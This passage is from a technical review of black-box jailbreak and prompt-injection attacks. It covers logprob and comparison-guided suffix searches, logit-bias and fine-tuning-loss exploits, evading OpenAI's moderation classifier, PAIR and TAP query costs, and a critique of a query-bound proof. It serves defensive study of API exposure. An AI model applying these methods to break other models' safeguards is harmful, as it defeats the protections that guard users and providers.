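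Claude 3 Sonnet was instead jailbroken by a transfer attack, using a prompt developed on GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo returned logprobs that could guide the search, and the resulting prompt also worked on Claude, which returned none. A provider that hides its logprobs may still be exposed if attacks transfer to its model from another provider's model that returns them.

### Hiding the scores on newer models

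We can learn little from the Claude results about how much withholding logprobs protects a model, because Andriushchenko and colleagues changed both the model and the attack. Prefilling also gave them more control over the reply than logprobs would have. A better test would attack the same model with and without access to its logprobs.

In *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) reran the logprob attack on newer models and compared it with a search that reads only text. Both searches change part of a suffix at random, but the text-only search decides whether to keep a change by showing the target model the old and new prompts and asking which is more likely to produce a compliant reply.

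This can work because random search depends only on whether the logprob rose, not by how much, and a one-word answer is enough to show that. Asking the model to rate a single input from 1 to 100 did not work. In a test with images, an open Qwen model almost always answered 0, 5 or 95, which is too coarse to show a small improvement. The model was more reliable when comparing inputs. It often missed a real improvement, which slows the search, but when it wrongly approved a change, the difference was usually small.

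Both searches started from the templates and suffixes of the 2024 attack and used 50 requests. The budget was 200 queries.

| Target model | Before the search | With logprobs | With comparisons | Average queries, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 100% | 100% | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 15.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 56% | 98% | 4.9 |
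| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | not available | 100% | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | not available | 40% | 79.3 |

On the three older models, hiding the logprobs would not have changed the success rate. On GPT-4.1 mini, the attack did better without them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pushing the model towards "Sure" may trigger its defences, while a comparison between two prompts looks harmless. If the small budget applied to both methods, it may also have limited the logprob attack, since the original allowed 50 times as many iterations in a single run. In a separate prompt injection test on GPT-4o, the two methods performed almost equally well, at 76.8% with logprobs and 75.0% with comparisons.

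These results probably overstate somewhat how well the text-only search works. The judges, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o mini, are weaker than the GPT-4 judge of 2024, and a harmful answer counted as a success even without a perfect score. The starting templates had also been tuned earlier, partly on models that returned log-probabilities, so an attacker who had never seen log-probabilities from any model might have started from a worse position.

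The query count for Claude Sonnet 4 also looks too low. The attack failed on 60% of the requests. If each failure had used all 200 queries, the average across all requests would be at least 120, but the table gives 79.3. Either the average covers only the successes or many failed searches stopped early. In the first case, counting each failure as 200 queries, as He and colleagues do, would raise the average to about 152.

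Zhang and colleagues argue that more capable models are easier to attack this way because they make better comparisons. A small Qwen model, with 3 billion parameters, gives some support for this because it always chose the first option, even when the order changed. But Claude Sonnet 4 was much harder to break than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so better safety training can outweigh better comparisons. GPT-4o mini refused to make the comparisons during jailbreak attempts, which left the search without feedback.

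Withholding logprobs stops the original attack, and it would probably matter most for a model that also refuses to compare prompts. The newest closed models in these tests date from 2025. The 2024 search cannot run on a stronger model such as GPT-6 Astra because it returns no logprobs, and whether comparisons would work there is unknown. Whatever the API returns, both kinds of search send long runs of prompts that differ by only a few tokens. This pattern could expose them, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that providers look for it.

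## How APIs have exposed scores and closed the gaps

Random search needs the logprob of "Sure", which an API may leave off its short list of likely tokens. In 2023 and 2024, researchers recovered these missing logprobs by combining ordinary features of OpenAI's API. Another group then got a similar signal from Google's fine-tuning service. Both companies later changed their settings, which made these attacks much more expensive or stopped them.

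### Reading a token that isn't on the list

OpenAI's API lets customers add a number, called a logit bias, to the logit of any token to make the model favour or avoid particular words. Until March 2024, the bias also affected the logprobs that the API returned, so a customer could use it to get any token into the returned list, read that token's logprob and correct for the bias.

In the three-token example, wording A gives "Sure" a probability of 0.1%, too low to appear in the list. Adding 10 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by *e*^10, about 22,000. If the attacker does this to "Sure", its probability rises to 95.7%, or odds of about 22 to 1, and it moves to the top of the list. The attacker can then divide 22 by 22,000 to recover the original odds of 1 to 1,000, or about 0.1%.

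*Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) used this method against a text-completion version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attack is a variant of GCG in which an open model, Mistral 7B, ranks a large batch of possible changes to the prompt, and GPT-3.5 scores only the most promising ones.

Hayase and colleagues tried to make the model reproduce 574 harmful sentences word for word, a stricter goal than a jailbreak. They allowed up to $1 per sentence and succeeded on 79.6% for 10 cents or less each and on 86.0% for 20 cents or less. The whole experiment cost $80. The starting prompt repeated the target sentence, and that prompt alone worked for 28% of the sentences. When they started from random text instead, they succeeded on only 2 of the first 20 sentences.

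These results show how precisely an attacker can steer the model, but they show little about what the attacker gains, since anyone running the attack already has the sentence. A test on open models gives a better idea of what the scores add. Hayase and colleagues used Vicuna-13B as the surrogate and Vicuna-7B as the target. Suffixes transferred without querying the target never produced the sentence, but 38.8% of attacks succeeded when the target's scores were used to choose among the surrogate's suggestions. Those attacks used a much larger query budget than the researchers allowed on GPT-3.5.

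The same researchers also attacked OpenAI's moderation model, a safeguard classifier that was free for developers. It returned a score from 0 to 1 for each category of harmful content, along with yes-or-no flags, so the attack didn't need logit bias. One suffix, developed on 20 harmful sentences, left 99.2% of 554 others unflagged. Without the suffix, about a third of all the sentences would have passed. The search took 2,000 requests, but each request carried 32 texts, so the classifier scored about 64,000. If OpenAI had returned only the flags, the attacker's feedback would have been much closer to one bit.

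OpenAI made the attack on GPT-3.5 harder in two steps. Until about September 2023, its API could return logprobs for text in the prompt, so an attacker could put the whole target sentence there and score it with one request. After that, Hayase and colleagues had to score the sentence one token at a time, resending everything before it with each request. For a 20-token prompt and a 20-token sentence, their formula gives 610 tokens instead of 40. In March 2024, OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the returned logprobs, which ended the method described above. A slower method, which needs several requests to estimate each value, still worked in May 2024 but cost significantly more.

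### Many cheap queries or a few expensive ones

*PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) used logit bias to jailbreak models. The attack uses an open model (Vicuna-7B) to compute gradients, propose changes to a suffix and discard the weaker ones. It then uses the target model's logprobs to choose which of the remaining changes to keep. The attacker can also train the open model on the target's replies during the search, so that the proposed changes fit the target better.

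The researchers ran PAL on 50 requests from AdvBench, with up to 25,000 queries for each, and judged by hand which answers were harmful. They compared it with TAP, in which an attacker model rewrites the request in ordinary language and needs only the text of the target's replies.

| Target model | Attack | Success rate | Average queries per success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | PAL | 84% | 2,800 | $0.40 |
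| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | TAP | 80% | 23 | $1.34 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | PAL | 74% | 6,100 | $0.88 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | TAP | 58% | 29 | $1.68 |
| Llama-2-7B | PAL | 42% | 13,400 | $1.93 |
| Llama-2-7B | TAP | 4% | 66 | $3.85 |

On the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, PAL used about 120 times as many queries as TAP but cost less than a third as much. Most PAL queries generate only one output token, whereas TAP uses GPT-4 to grade its attempts. GPT-4 accounts for $4.21 of the $5.34 cost of a full TAP run. The comparison favours PAL somewhat, because the PAL researchers did the grading themselves and the cost excludes their time.

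The prices also leave out failed attacks. A PAL run that used all 25,000 queries cost about $3.60. Including the eight failures raises PAL's cost per success from $0.40 to about $1.09, and including TAP's failures raises its cost from $1.34 to about $2.68. PAL is still cheaper, though its many queries make the attacker easier to detect.

Training the open model didn't always help. Without this training, PAL succeeded on 78% of requests on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, at $0.24 per success. On Llama-2-7B it succeeded on 48%, slightly more than with training. When Sitawarin and colleagues removed the open model and chose changes at random, the rate on Llama-2-7B fell to 26%. So the logprobs were useful alone but worked better with an open model to suggest changes.

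The logprobs were also only a rough guide to whether an attack would succeed. PAL was designed to make the target model begin its answer with a fixed sentence agreeing to the request. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo produced that exact sentence for only 18% of requests, although it gave a harmful answer to 84%. Often it agreed in slightly different words or gave the harmful content without agreeing first.

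PAL needed logit bias whenever the target token was not among the top five, so OpenAI's March 2024 change affected it too. Sitawarin and colleagues had considered a broader defence, removing both logprobs and logit bias, but objected that this would make the API much less useful and still wouldn't stop TAP. OpenAI's narrower change kept both features but stopped customers from using logit bias to reveal more logprobs.

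### Training loss in place of logprobs

Fine-tuning trains a model further on a customer's own examples. The provider runs the training and reports the loss so the customer can see whether it is working. This loss measures much the same thing as the loss in GCG, namely how unlikely the model was to give the desired reply.

*Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker could use the losses reported during fine-tuning to compare prompts. The attacker submits many versions of a prompt as training examples, each paired with the reply the attacker wants, and chooses settings so weak that the training hardly changes the model. The reported losses then show roughly how likely the original model was to give that reply to each version. These estimates were noisy, especially for short replies, but good enough to guide a search for effective prompts.

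They tested this on Gemini with 40 human-written prompt injections from a public benchmark. The attack added tokens before and after each one. As a control, they ran the same search with random numbers in place of the losses.

| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original injection | 27.5% | 42.5% |
| Search guided by random numbers | 43.8% | 61.3% |
| Search guided by training loss | 65.3% | 82.0% |
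| Time per injection, guided by loss | 60 hours | 15 hours |

The control did better than the original injections partly because Labunets and colleagues scored every version found during the search and counted the best one. The fair comparison is between the two searches, and using the training loss added about 21 points on each model. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, where they only tried the finished attacks from those searches, the loss made little difference.

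Google didn't charge for fine-tuning at the time, so the researchers paid only to generate the replies they scored, which came to under $10 for all the attacks. The main constraint was time. Each injection took 90 fine-tuning jobs, and each job scored 1,000 versions of the prompt, so 40 injections required about 3.6 million scores per model. Labunets and colleagues count each job as one query and contrast these 90 queries with the 15 million that Google had used in a test of its own, but Google was also looking for text that worked across many examples, which is harder.

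The same method could in principle guide a jailbreak, because the attacker can choose any reply, including one that agrees to a harmful request. The success rates probably don't apply to jailbreaks, though, because many of the injections asked for something that safety training doesn't forbid, such as a wrong answer to a question about code. Injections that sent users to a fake password-reset page, which is closer to what models learn to refuse, succeeded only about 10% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 20% on Gemini 1.0 Pro.

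For a jailbreak, the attacker would also have to upload openly harmful requests as training data. Some providers scan for these, although other researchers have got past such scans by disguising the data. An attacker who can get past the scans might prefer to train the model to stop refusing.

Labunets and colleagues told Google about the attack in November 2024. In early April 2025, Google restricted its training settings to stop customers from using very weak training or matching a loss to a single example. OpenAI had begun enforcing its own minimum training strength around January 2025, while the researchers were testing the method on GPT-4 models. They had not yet reported anything to OpenAI and don't know why it made the change.

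Soon afterwards, the Gemini API stopped supporting fine-tuning. Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*, last updated in August 2025, attributes this to the retirement of Gemini 1.5 Flash in May, which left no model that supported fine-tuning. At least one developer, angusma, seems to have learned of the change only when requests stopped working, and asked about it on Google's forum in *Google disabled createTunedModel action?*. The reply recommended Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses.

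### What providers return in late 2026

The table gives the latest date for which each entry is known to be correct. Where a feature varies by model, the table lists the models concerned.

| Provider | Feature | What customers get | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Logprobs | Up to 20 tokens per position with reasoning off; none on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol | Late 2026 | OpenAI's API guides |
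| OpenAI | Fine-tuning | Available, with a minimum training strength | April 2025 | Labunets and colleagues |
| Google | Logprobs | None on Gemini 3.X models | 2026 | A reply on Google's forum |
| Google | Fine-tuning | On Vertex AI only | August 2025 | Google |
| Anthropic | Logprobs | None through its OpenAI-compatible interface | Late 2026 | Anthropic's compatibility page |
| Anthropic | Prefilling | An error on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Anthropic |
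| Anthropic | Reasoning text | A summary, on request, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Anthropic |
| GooseAI, a host of open models | Logprobs | The whole vocabulary | Early 2024 | Sitawarin and colleagues |

What a host of open-weight models returns matters less for security, since the weights are public anyway.

OpenAI has both removed logprobs and brought them back. In the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer reports losing them after moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini. A reply adds that no reasoning model had offered them since o1-preview. A user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* says they returned with GPT-5.1, apparently without an announcement. GPT-5.2 also provided them with reasoning set to "none", which OpenAI lists as that model's default. An attacker who needs logprobs may therefore gain or lose them from one model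 to its successor.

Anthropic's restrictions mainly cover the model's reasoning. When it launched Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in May 2025, the API began to return a summary of the reasoning by default and the full reasoning only in encrypted form. Customers send the encrypted blocks back with each new message so that Claude can use its earlier reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that some users edited the earlier conversation to make Claude decrypt and print its reasoning. For API accounts created since August 31, 2026, several newer models reject conversations edited this way. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, reject them for every account.

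Anthropic says it made this change because of distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on Claude's outputs, sometimes collected through thousands of fake accounts. Although jailbreaks are not the main concern, the change may make them harder, since an attacker can learn why a prompt failed by reading the model's reasoning.

Some newer Claude models also no longer let customers change the temperature. Anthropic's release notes list this for Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026 and Claude Sonnet 5 in June. An attacker who can't set the temperature to 0 gets replies that vary more by chance, and so needs more replies to tell whether a small change to the prompt has helped.

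### Why providers return scores at all

Developers have ordinary uses for logprobs. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes using them to judge how confident the model is when it classifies text. An application can then send uncertain cases to a person. The developer who moved to GPT-5 mini had used them for the same purpose and was looking for a replacement. Fine-tuning customers need the training loss to tell whether the model is learning from their examples.

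Removing features can also break working software. When Anthropic stopped supporting prefilling on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, ProAndMax complained in *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change* that there had been no deprecation period. Anthropic acknowledges that editing earlier messages has legitimate uses, such as shortening a long conversation, and has added other ways to do this.

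Labunets and colleagues see a fundamental conflict between usefulness and security, because the information that helps developers also helps attackers. Their own attack suggests the conflict is less severe. It depended on training so weak that the model learned almost nothing, which few customers would want. Google's minimum training strength may inconvenience some developers who prefer weaker training, but it leaves the service useful for most.

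OpenAI's March 2024 change similarly blocked the attackers' method while leaving developers' use of logprobs almost intact. To judge confidence, developers mainly need the logprobs of the most likely answers, while the attacks needed those of tokens the model was very unlikely to choose. The change works less well against ordinary random search, because a good template can get "Sure" onto the list of returned tokens without any logit bias.

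Removing scores also hinders researchers. Labunets and colleagues could check what Gemini's training loss meant because Vertex AI still returned average logprobs. A tester who had only TAP, which doesn't use scores, would have concluded that Llama-2-7B was nearly unbreakable.

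## How many queries a logit saves: measuring the information in each response

A provider deciding whether to return logprobs would want to know how many queries they save an attacker. The experiments so far answer this only for particular models and attacks. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, Masahiro Kaneko and Timothy Baldwin propose a general answer. They measure how much an attacker learns from each response and use this to derive what they present as the smallest number of queries any attack could need. Their proof contains an error, and the number is not a true minimum. Their underlying idea is more reliable: an attacker who learns twice as much per response needs about half as many queries.

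### Bits per response

Kaneko and Baldwin treat an attack as an attempt to learn a hidden property, T, from what the service returns, Z. For a jailbreak, T is whether the attack succeeds. The mutual information between Z and T, written I, is the amount by which one response reduces the attacker's uncertainty about T. If success and failure are equally likely, the attacker starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, so a response that reveals T carries 1 bit. A response unrelated to T carries none.

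Most responses fall somewhere between. For an attacker willing to be wrong with probability ε, the formula is

N ≥ log2(1/ε) / I

With ε = 0.01, the numerator is 6.64. The table shows the result for three levels of information, and how often a yes-or-no clue would have to be right to provide that much.

| Clue is right | Information per response | Claimed minimum number of queries |
|---|---|---|
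| 56% of the time | 0.01 bit | 664 |
| 68% of the time | 0.1 bit | 66 |
| 89% of the time | 0.5 bit | 13 |

The number of queries is inversely proportional to the information in each response but depends only weakly on the error. Cutting the error a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, only doubles the number of queries.

Suppose an attacker has a prompt that is equally likely to behave like wording A or wording B from the earlier example, and wants to know which. At temperature 0, both produce "Sorry", so the text provides no information. If the service samples at random, "Sure" opens one reply in 1,000 with A and one in 25 with B, so a single reply provides about 0.017 bit. The logprob of "Sure" distinguishes A from B in one call, so it provides the full bit, nearly 60 times as much as the sampled text.

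### A thousand queries, a hundred, a few dozen

Kaneko and Baldwin tested their formula on seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. They tried to jailbreak models, extract hidden system prompts and recover articles that they had made a model unlearn. The attacker saw the text alone, the text with logits, the text with the model's reasoning, or all three. Each attack could use up to 2,000 queries.

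With text alone, attacks needed about a thousand queries. Logits cut this to about a hundred, and visible reasoning to a few dozen. The paper is inconsistent about these figures. Its conclusion says the median for jailbreaks fell from "thousands of queries to tens", while its results section says that showing both logits and reasoning saves roughly a factor of ten. It also doesn't explain how it counted attacks that reached the query cap, which matters because the typical text-only attack used half the allowed queries.

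To test the inverse relation, Kaneko and Baldwin plotted queries against information on logarithmic scales, where it appears as a line with a slope of −1. They used two adaptive attacks, which change the prompt in response to earlier replies: a variant of GCG and the rewriting attack PAIR. The slopes for these lay between −1.03 and −0.97 on every model. (One of the underlying tests, on DeepSeek-R1, did find a significant difference from −1, although the text says that none did. With around 20 tests, one such result is about what chance would produce.)

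The non-adaptive attack, which submits paraphrases of the request until one works, had slopes between −0.32 and 0.26. By design, it does not use logits, so it gained nothing from them. The contrast shows that extra information in a response saves queries only if the attacker has a method that uses it.

Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 reduced the information in each response and raised the number of queries. But a low temperature can also help an attacker by making prompts easier to compare. Which effect is larger will depend on the attack.

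### Visible reasoning

Visible reasoning saved the most queries in the experiment, and it also prompted the research. In *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where both researchers work, Kaneko recalls wondering whether the reasoning that DeepSeek had begun to display would make attacks easier.

The worry is plausible because the reasoning can show why a prompt failed. In the experiment, PAIR's attacker model received both the refusal and the reasoning before writing its next attempt.

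The size of the effect is uncertain, though, because the experiment changed more than what the attacker could see. GPT-4o mini and the OLMo 2 models don't normally produce separate reasoning, so Kaneko and Baldwin asked them to think step by step. That instruction can change the answer itself. A cleaner test would make the model reason every time and hide the reasoning from some attackers. DeepSeek-R1, which always reasons, would suit such a test, but the headline figures combine its results with those of the other models.

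*When Reasoning Leaks Membership* (2026) gives some independent support from membership inference, in which the attacker tries to find out whether a model's training data included a particular document. Visible reasoning raised balanced accuracy, which weights members and non-members equally, by around 23.8%. Even simple attacks that read the reasoning did better than earlier ones that queried the model repeatedly without it. Membership also fits the theory better than a jailbreak does, because whether a document was in the training data doesn't depend on the attacker's prompt.

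### The error in the proof

The formula can't be a lower bound on the number of queries. If a single response settles a yes-or-no question with even odds, I is 1 bit and the attacker needs one query, but the formula gives 6.64, which means at least seven queries.

The proof starts from Fano's inequality, which links an attacker's error rate to the total information received. For a yes-or-no property with even odds, it gives

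N × I ≥ 1 − h(ε), where h(ε) = −ε log2(ε) − (1 − ε) log2(1 − ε)

Here h is the binary entropy, the uncertainty in a yes-or-no outcome with probability ε. At ε = 0.01 it equals 0.08, so the attacker needs at least 0.92 bits in total. The right-hand side never exceeds 1, however small the error, because a yes-or-no property contains only one bit. Fano's inequality therefore can't produce a bound that grows as log2(1/ε).

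Kaneko and Baldwin's result doesn't follow from their argument. They note that the entropy term is smaller than log2(1/ε) and conclude that N × I must be at least log2(1/ε). But replacing the entropy term with log2(1/ε) gives N × I ≥ 1 − 6.64, which is true of every attack because the right-hand side is negative.

For a long hidden text, the simplified formula instead gives a bound that is valid but far too low to be useful. Suppose an attacker wants to recover a system prompt with 1,000 bits of uncertainty. At 1% error, the version of Fano's inequality that the paper gives for this case requires at least 989 bits in total, while the simplified formula requires only 6.64.

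A bound that grows with the logarithm of 1/ε uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead of mutual information. This divergence is the average logarithm of how many times more likely a response is if T is yes than if T is no, taken over the responses the model would give if T were yes. Unlike the mutual information about a yes-or-no property, it has no upper limit. It adds up across queries, even when the attacker chooses each prompt after seeing the earlier responses.

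*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) states this addition rule together with the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, under which the error is at least a quarter of exp(−KL) when the odds are even. The two combine to give

N ≥ ln(1/(4ε)) / KL

where KL is the largest divergence that any one query can achieve. The inequality is a standard tool for this purpose, and *Minimax optimal testing by classification* (2023) uses an equivalent form for its own lower bounds.

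The attacker who must tell A from B by reading sampled text provides a check on all of these formulas. At 1% error, they give:

| Calculation | Queries |
|---|---|
| Fano's inequality | At least 53 |
| KL bound | At least 90 |
| Best possible test with a fixed number of replies | 177 |
| Kaneko and Baldwin's formula | At least 382 |

The best test collects 177 replies and chooses B if at least two of them begin with "Sure". The claimed minimum is more than twice that number. The KL bound is correct but somewhat low. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) gives a sharper constant, which raises the bound only from 90 to 99.

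For a fixed yes-or-no property with even odds, 382 queries are always enough for a well-informed attacker to reach the chosen error rate, ε. This follows from a result that Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence*: log2(1/ε) divided by that divergence is a number of independent samples that is always enough to tell two distributions apart. When the odds are even, the divergence equals the mutual information. The result doesn't show that an attacker needs all 382 queries, so a provider can't assume that attackers with fewer will fail.

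Kaneko and Baldwin also argue that an attacker can match their minimum, but their proof treats mutual information as the average of two KL divergences, one in each direction. In the example, that average is 0.105 bit, about six times the mutual information of 0.017 bit. The minimum is still achievable for this kind of problem because of the result of Richter and colleagues.

With even odds and weak evidence, halving the information in each response still roughly doubles the number of queries needed. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024) explain in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* that the number of samples in this case grows as log(1/ε), where ε is the error rate, divided by the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of difference. That distance and the mutual information stay within a constant factor of each other. They also note that applying Fano's inequality directly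 gives too low a bound for some small error rates, which is why the proof can fail even though the scaling is about right.

The even-odds condition matters because a well-defended model refuses nearly every prompt. Pensia and colleagues show that when one answer is much more likely than the other, the number of samples needed can depend on which one is more likely, and the logarithmic factor sometimes disappears.

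### Searching is different from guessing

Even if the proof were correct, it would address the wrong problem. A jailbreaker needs a prompt that works, and learning a fact about the model may not provide one. For example, an attacker could become certain that a model will refuse a given prompt, which counts as zero error in the theory, and still have no jailbreak.

The paper is unclear about what T is. In the theorem, T is a fixed property that exists before the first query, but in the set-up, Kaneko and Baldwin compute it from the model's reply, so it can change with every prompt. Under the second definition, if the attacker sees the reply, its text alone determines T, and logits or reasoning can't add information about it. The increases they measured would then show only that the extra data made success easier for their estimator to detect.

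An attacker can also succeed without learning anything. If each new paraphrase has an independent 1% chance of working, 459 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one success. In general, reducing the chance that every attempt fails to ε takes about ln(1/ε)/p attempts, where p is each attempt's chance of success. The number of attempts therefore grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, even though the attacker ignores every refusal.

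This weakens the paper's claim that leaking even a little information causes a sudden drop in the number of queries needed, from about 1/ε to log(1/ε). (The abstract calls the higher number quadratic, which doesn't match 1/ε.) The claim also conflicts with the formula. At 1% error, an attacker with no information would need about 100 queries, while one who receives 0.01 bit per response would need at least 664.

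The multi-armed bandit, a model from statistics, fits this kind of search better. In it, someone repeatedly chooses among options and sees a result only for the option chosen. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) applies this model to 70 existing jailbreaks on 15 models, using an algorithm that learns which jailbreaks work. On safety-trained models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss family, the algorithm raised the success rate by around 40% compared with the strongest single jailbreaks.

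*On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann and Cappé, 2014) gives lower bounds on the number of trials needed to find the best options in a bandit problem. Such bounds would be a more natural starting point for a theory of jailbreak queries. But they apply most directly to choosing from a fixed list, and a program that edits a suffix has far too many options to try each one even once.

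### How the experiment measured things

The close fit to a slope of −1 still needs an explanation, and the way the information was measured makes it hard to explain. Nobody can read mutual information directly from a language model's responses, so Kaneko and Baldwin trained a small network, built on the language model RoBERTa, to tell matching pairs of responses and success labels from mismatched ones. They used three training objectives and kept the highest estimate. They call the result conservative because each objective aims at a lower bound on the true information.

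A provider that underestimates the information in each response will overestimate how many queries an attack needs. If the true figure is 0.1 bit and the network estimates only 0.05, the formula gives 133 queries instead of 66, and the service looks twice as safe as it would with the correct value.

A jailbreak attempt counted as successful if OpenAI's moderation service flagged the reply as harmful in any category. The service doesn't check whether the reply answers the request, so a vague or useless answer on a violent subject might count. It can also miss harmful text. With an earlier version, adding a suffix hid nearly all of a set of harmful sentences.

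The experiment ran a version of GCG on GPT-4o mini, whose weights are secret. The paper's appendix shows that this version uses no gradients. It works through the suffix one position at a time and keeps the token that most favours accepting words over refusing ones in the reply. It reads the likelihoods of these words from the API when logits are available and otherwise estimates them by sampling replies. This method is closer to the random search on logprobs than to the original GCG.

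Some of the saving from logits results from this design. If the program draws ten replies to estimate what one set of logits would show, the text-only attack needs ten times as many queries, whichever model it attacks. The paper doesn't give the number of samples, so readers can't tell how much of the drop from a thousand queries to a hundred comes from this choice.

The query counts are also surprisingly low for a method that tests every candidate token at each position. With a typical GCG shortlist of 512 candidates, choosing one token would take about five times the reported hundred queries. PAIR needs far fewer queries and may have lowered the average, but it seems likely that the candidate list was very short or that the count omits some calls.

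### What a provider can use

With access to logits, an attack that would otherwise have to estimate them by sampling could plausibly need only a tenth as many queries. This doesn't hold for every attack. On GPT-4.1 mini, the search that asked the model to compare prompts did better than the one guided by logprobs.

Pensia and colleagues' results suggest why so little feedback can be enough. They show that reducing each observation to a single bit increases the number of samples needed by at most a logarithmic factor, provided the yes-or-no question is well chosen. In the comparison attack, the attacker chooses the question. A filter's block notice is also one bit, but the provider sets the threshold for blocking, and most of the attacker's early attempts may get the same result.

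Results from a newer attack are also mixed. *SPORE* (Cui, Yue and colleagues, 2026) extracted private details such as phone numbers from the memory of AI agents, using either text alone or text with logprobs. On GPT-5.4, the first attempt succeeded 69% of the time with text alone and 73% with logprobs. On GPT-5.4-mini, it succeeded 61% of the time with text alone and 45% with logprobs.

These rates slightly understate the value of the logprobs, because the text-only version counts as a success if the right answer is among 20 candidates, which the attacker must then try out. The logprob version gives a single answer, so it saves later guesses but hardly any queries to the model.

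MBZUAI's article suggests that a provider treat disclosure as a budget, multiplying the bits per response by the queries allowed per hour to get a ceiling on the attacker's progress. A provider that returns more information could compensate with a stricter rate limit. The trade-off is sensible, but the ceiling isn't safe to rely on. In the A-and-B example, the predicted minimum was 382 queries, so a provider that allowed 300 would expect to be safe, but the attacker would have needed only 177.

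Estimates of bits per response could still help a provider compare two versions of an API, such as one with logprobs and one without, under the same attack. The number of queries the strongest known attacks have needed would be a better guide for choosing a query limit.

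## Eleven text-only attacks under the same query budget

A provider choosing a query limit needs to know how many calls the best text-only attacks take. The original papers are a poor guide because researchers usually give each new attack whatever number of calls suits it. In August 2026, He and colleagues reran eleven published attacks that use only the text of the target's replies, giving each the same limit on target calls.

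### Templates, random changes and rewriting

The simplest attacks are fixed templates, which are prompts a person wrote with a gap for the harmful request. The comparison included three sets. CodeAttack presents the request as a programming task, CipherChat encodes it, and DeepInception places it inside a story. An attacker tries each template once, so a set of eight takes at most eight calls, and further calls can't improve the results.

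Best-of-N (BoN) makes small random changes to the spelling of the request and sends one version after another until one works. It ignores the content of the refusals and doesn't need a second model.

The other seven attacks use an attacker model to write or rewrite prompts. PAIR and TAP revise a prompt after reading the target's reply. ReNeLLM rewrites the request and puts the result into a ready-made scenario. AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer vary existing jailbreaks, while AutoDAN-Turbo and Rainbow Teaming collect and reuse strategies. The original AutoDAN is a white-box attack that uses token scores, according to *SoK*, the survey by Xu and colleagues, but He and colleagues tested a text-only version.

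### How PAIR and TAP search

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced PAIR, which repeats four steps:

1. The attacker model proposes a prompt.
2. The target model replies to that prompt alone, without seeing earlier attempts.
3. A judge decides whether the reply is a jailbreak.
4. If it isn't, the attacker model reads the prompt, the reply and the verdict, and writes a revised prompt.

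The paper reports that PAIR often needs fewer than twenty queries. Its averages support this for Vicuna-13B but not for most other models. These averages include only successful attacks. PAIR stopped working on a request after 90 queries, so the last column below counts each failure as 90.

| Target model | Success rate | Queries per success | Queries per request, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
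| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 | 20 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 41 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 58 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51% | 33.0 | 61 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 56.0 | 89 |

Revising prompts contributes less to PAIR than its design suggests. Chao and colleagues found that a conversation with the attacker model was most likely to produce a jailbreak on the first or second attempt, so they ran 30 separate conversations of up to three attempts each. Conversations of more than 50 attempts did worse because the attacker model got stuck in a loop.

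*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extends PAIR into TAP. In each round, the attacker model writes several variations of every remaining prompt (branching). An evaluator model discards variations that no longer ask for the same thing before they reach the target (pruning). The evaluator then scores the target's replies to the rest, and TAP keeps only the highest-scoring prompts for the next round. PAIR is the special case with no branching or pruning.

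Discarding prompts early saves queries because a prompt that has drifted off topic can't succeed, even if the target answers it in full. On GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84% of requests with an average of 22.5 queries. Without early pruning, it succeeded on 72% and averaged 55.4 queries. Without branching, it succeeded on 48%, even though Mehrotra and colleagues ran that version up to 40 times per request.

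TAP also had a higher success rate than PAIR on most targets while using fewer queries, for example 94% against 78% on GPT-4o. On Claude 3 Opus, TAP succeeded more often (60% against 24%) but used about twice as many queries (116 against 55). Adding Llama Guard as a filter on GPT-4o's replies didn't lower TAP's success rate, but it raised the average number of queries from 16.2 to 50.0.

The same experiments provide some evidence that attacks in ordinary language transfer better than gibberish suffixes. Of 49 TAP jailbreaks found on Vicuna-13B, 20 also worked on GPT-4o, while none of 50 GCG suffixes found on the same model did.

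### The ranking depends on the budget

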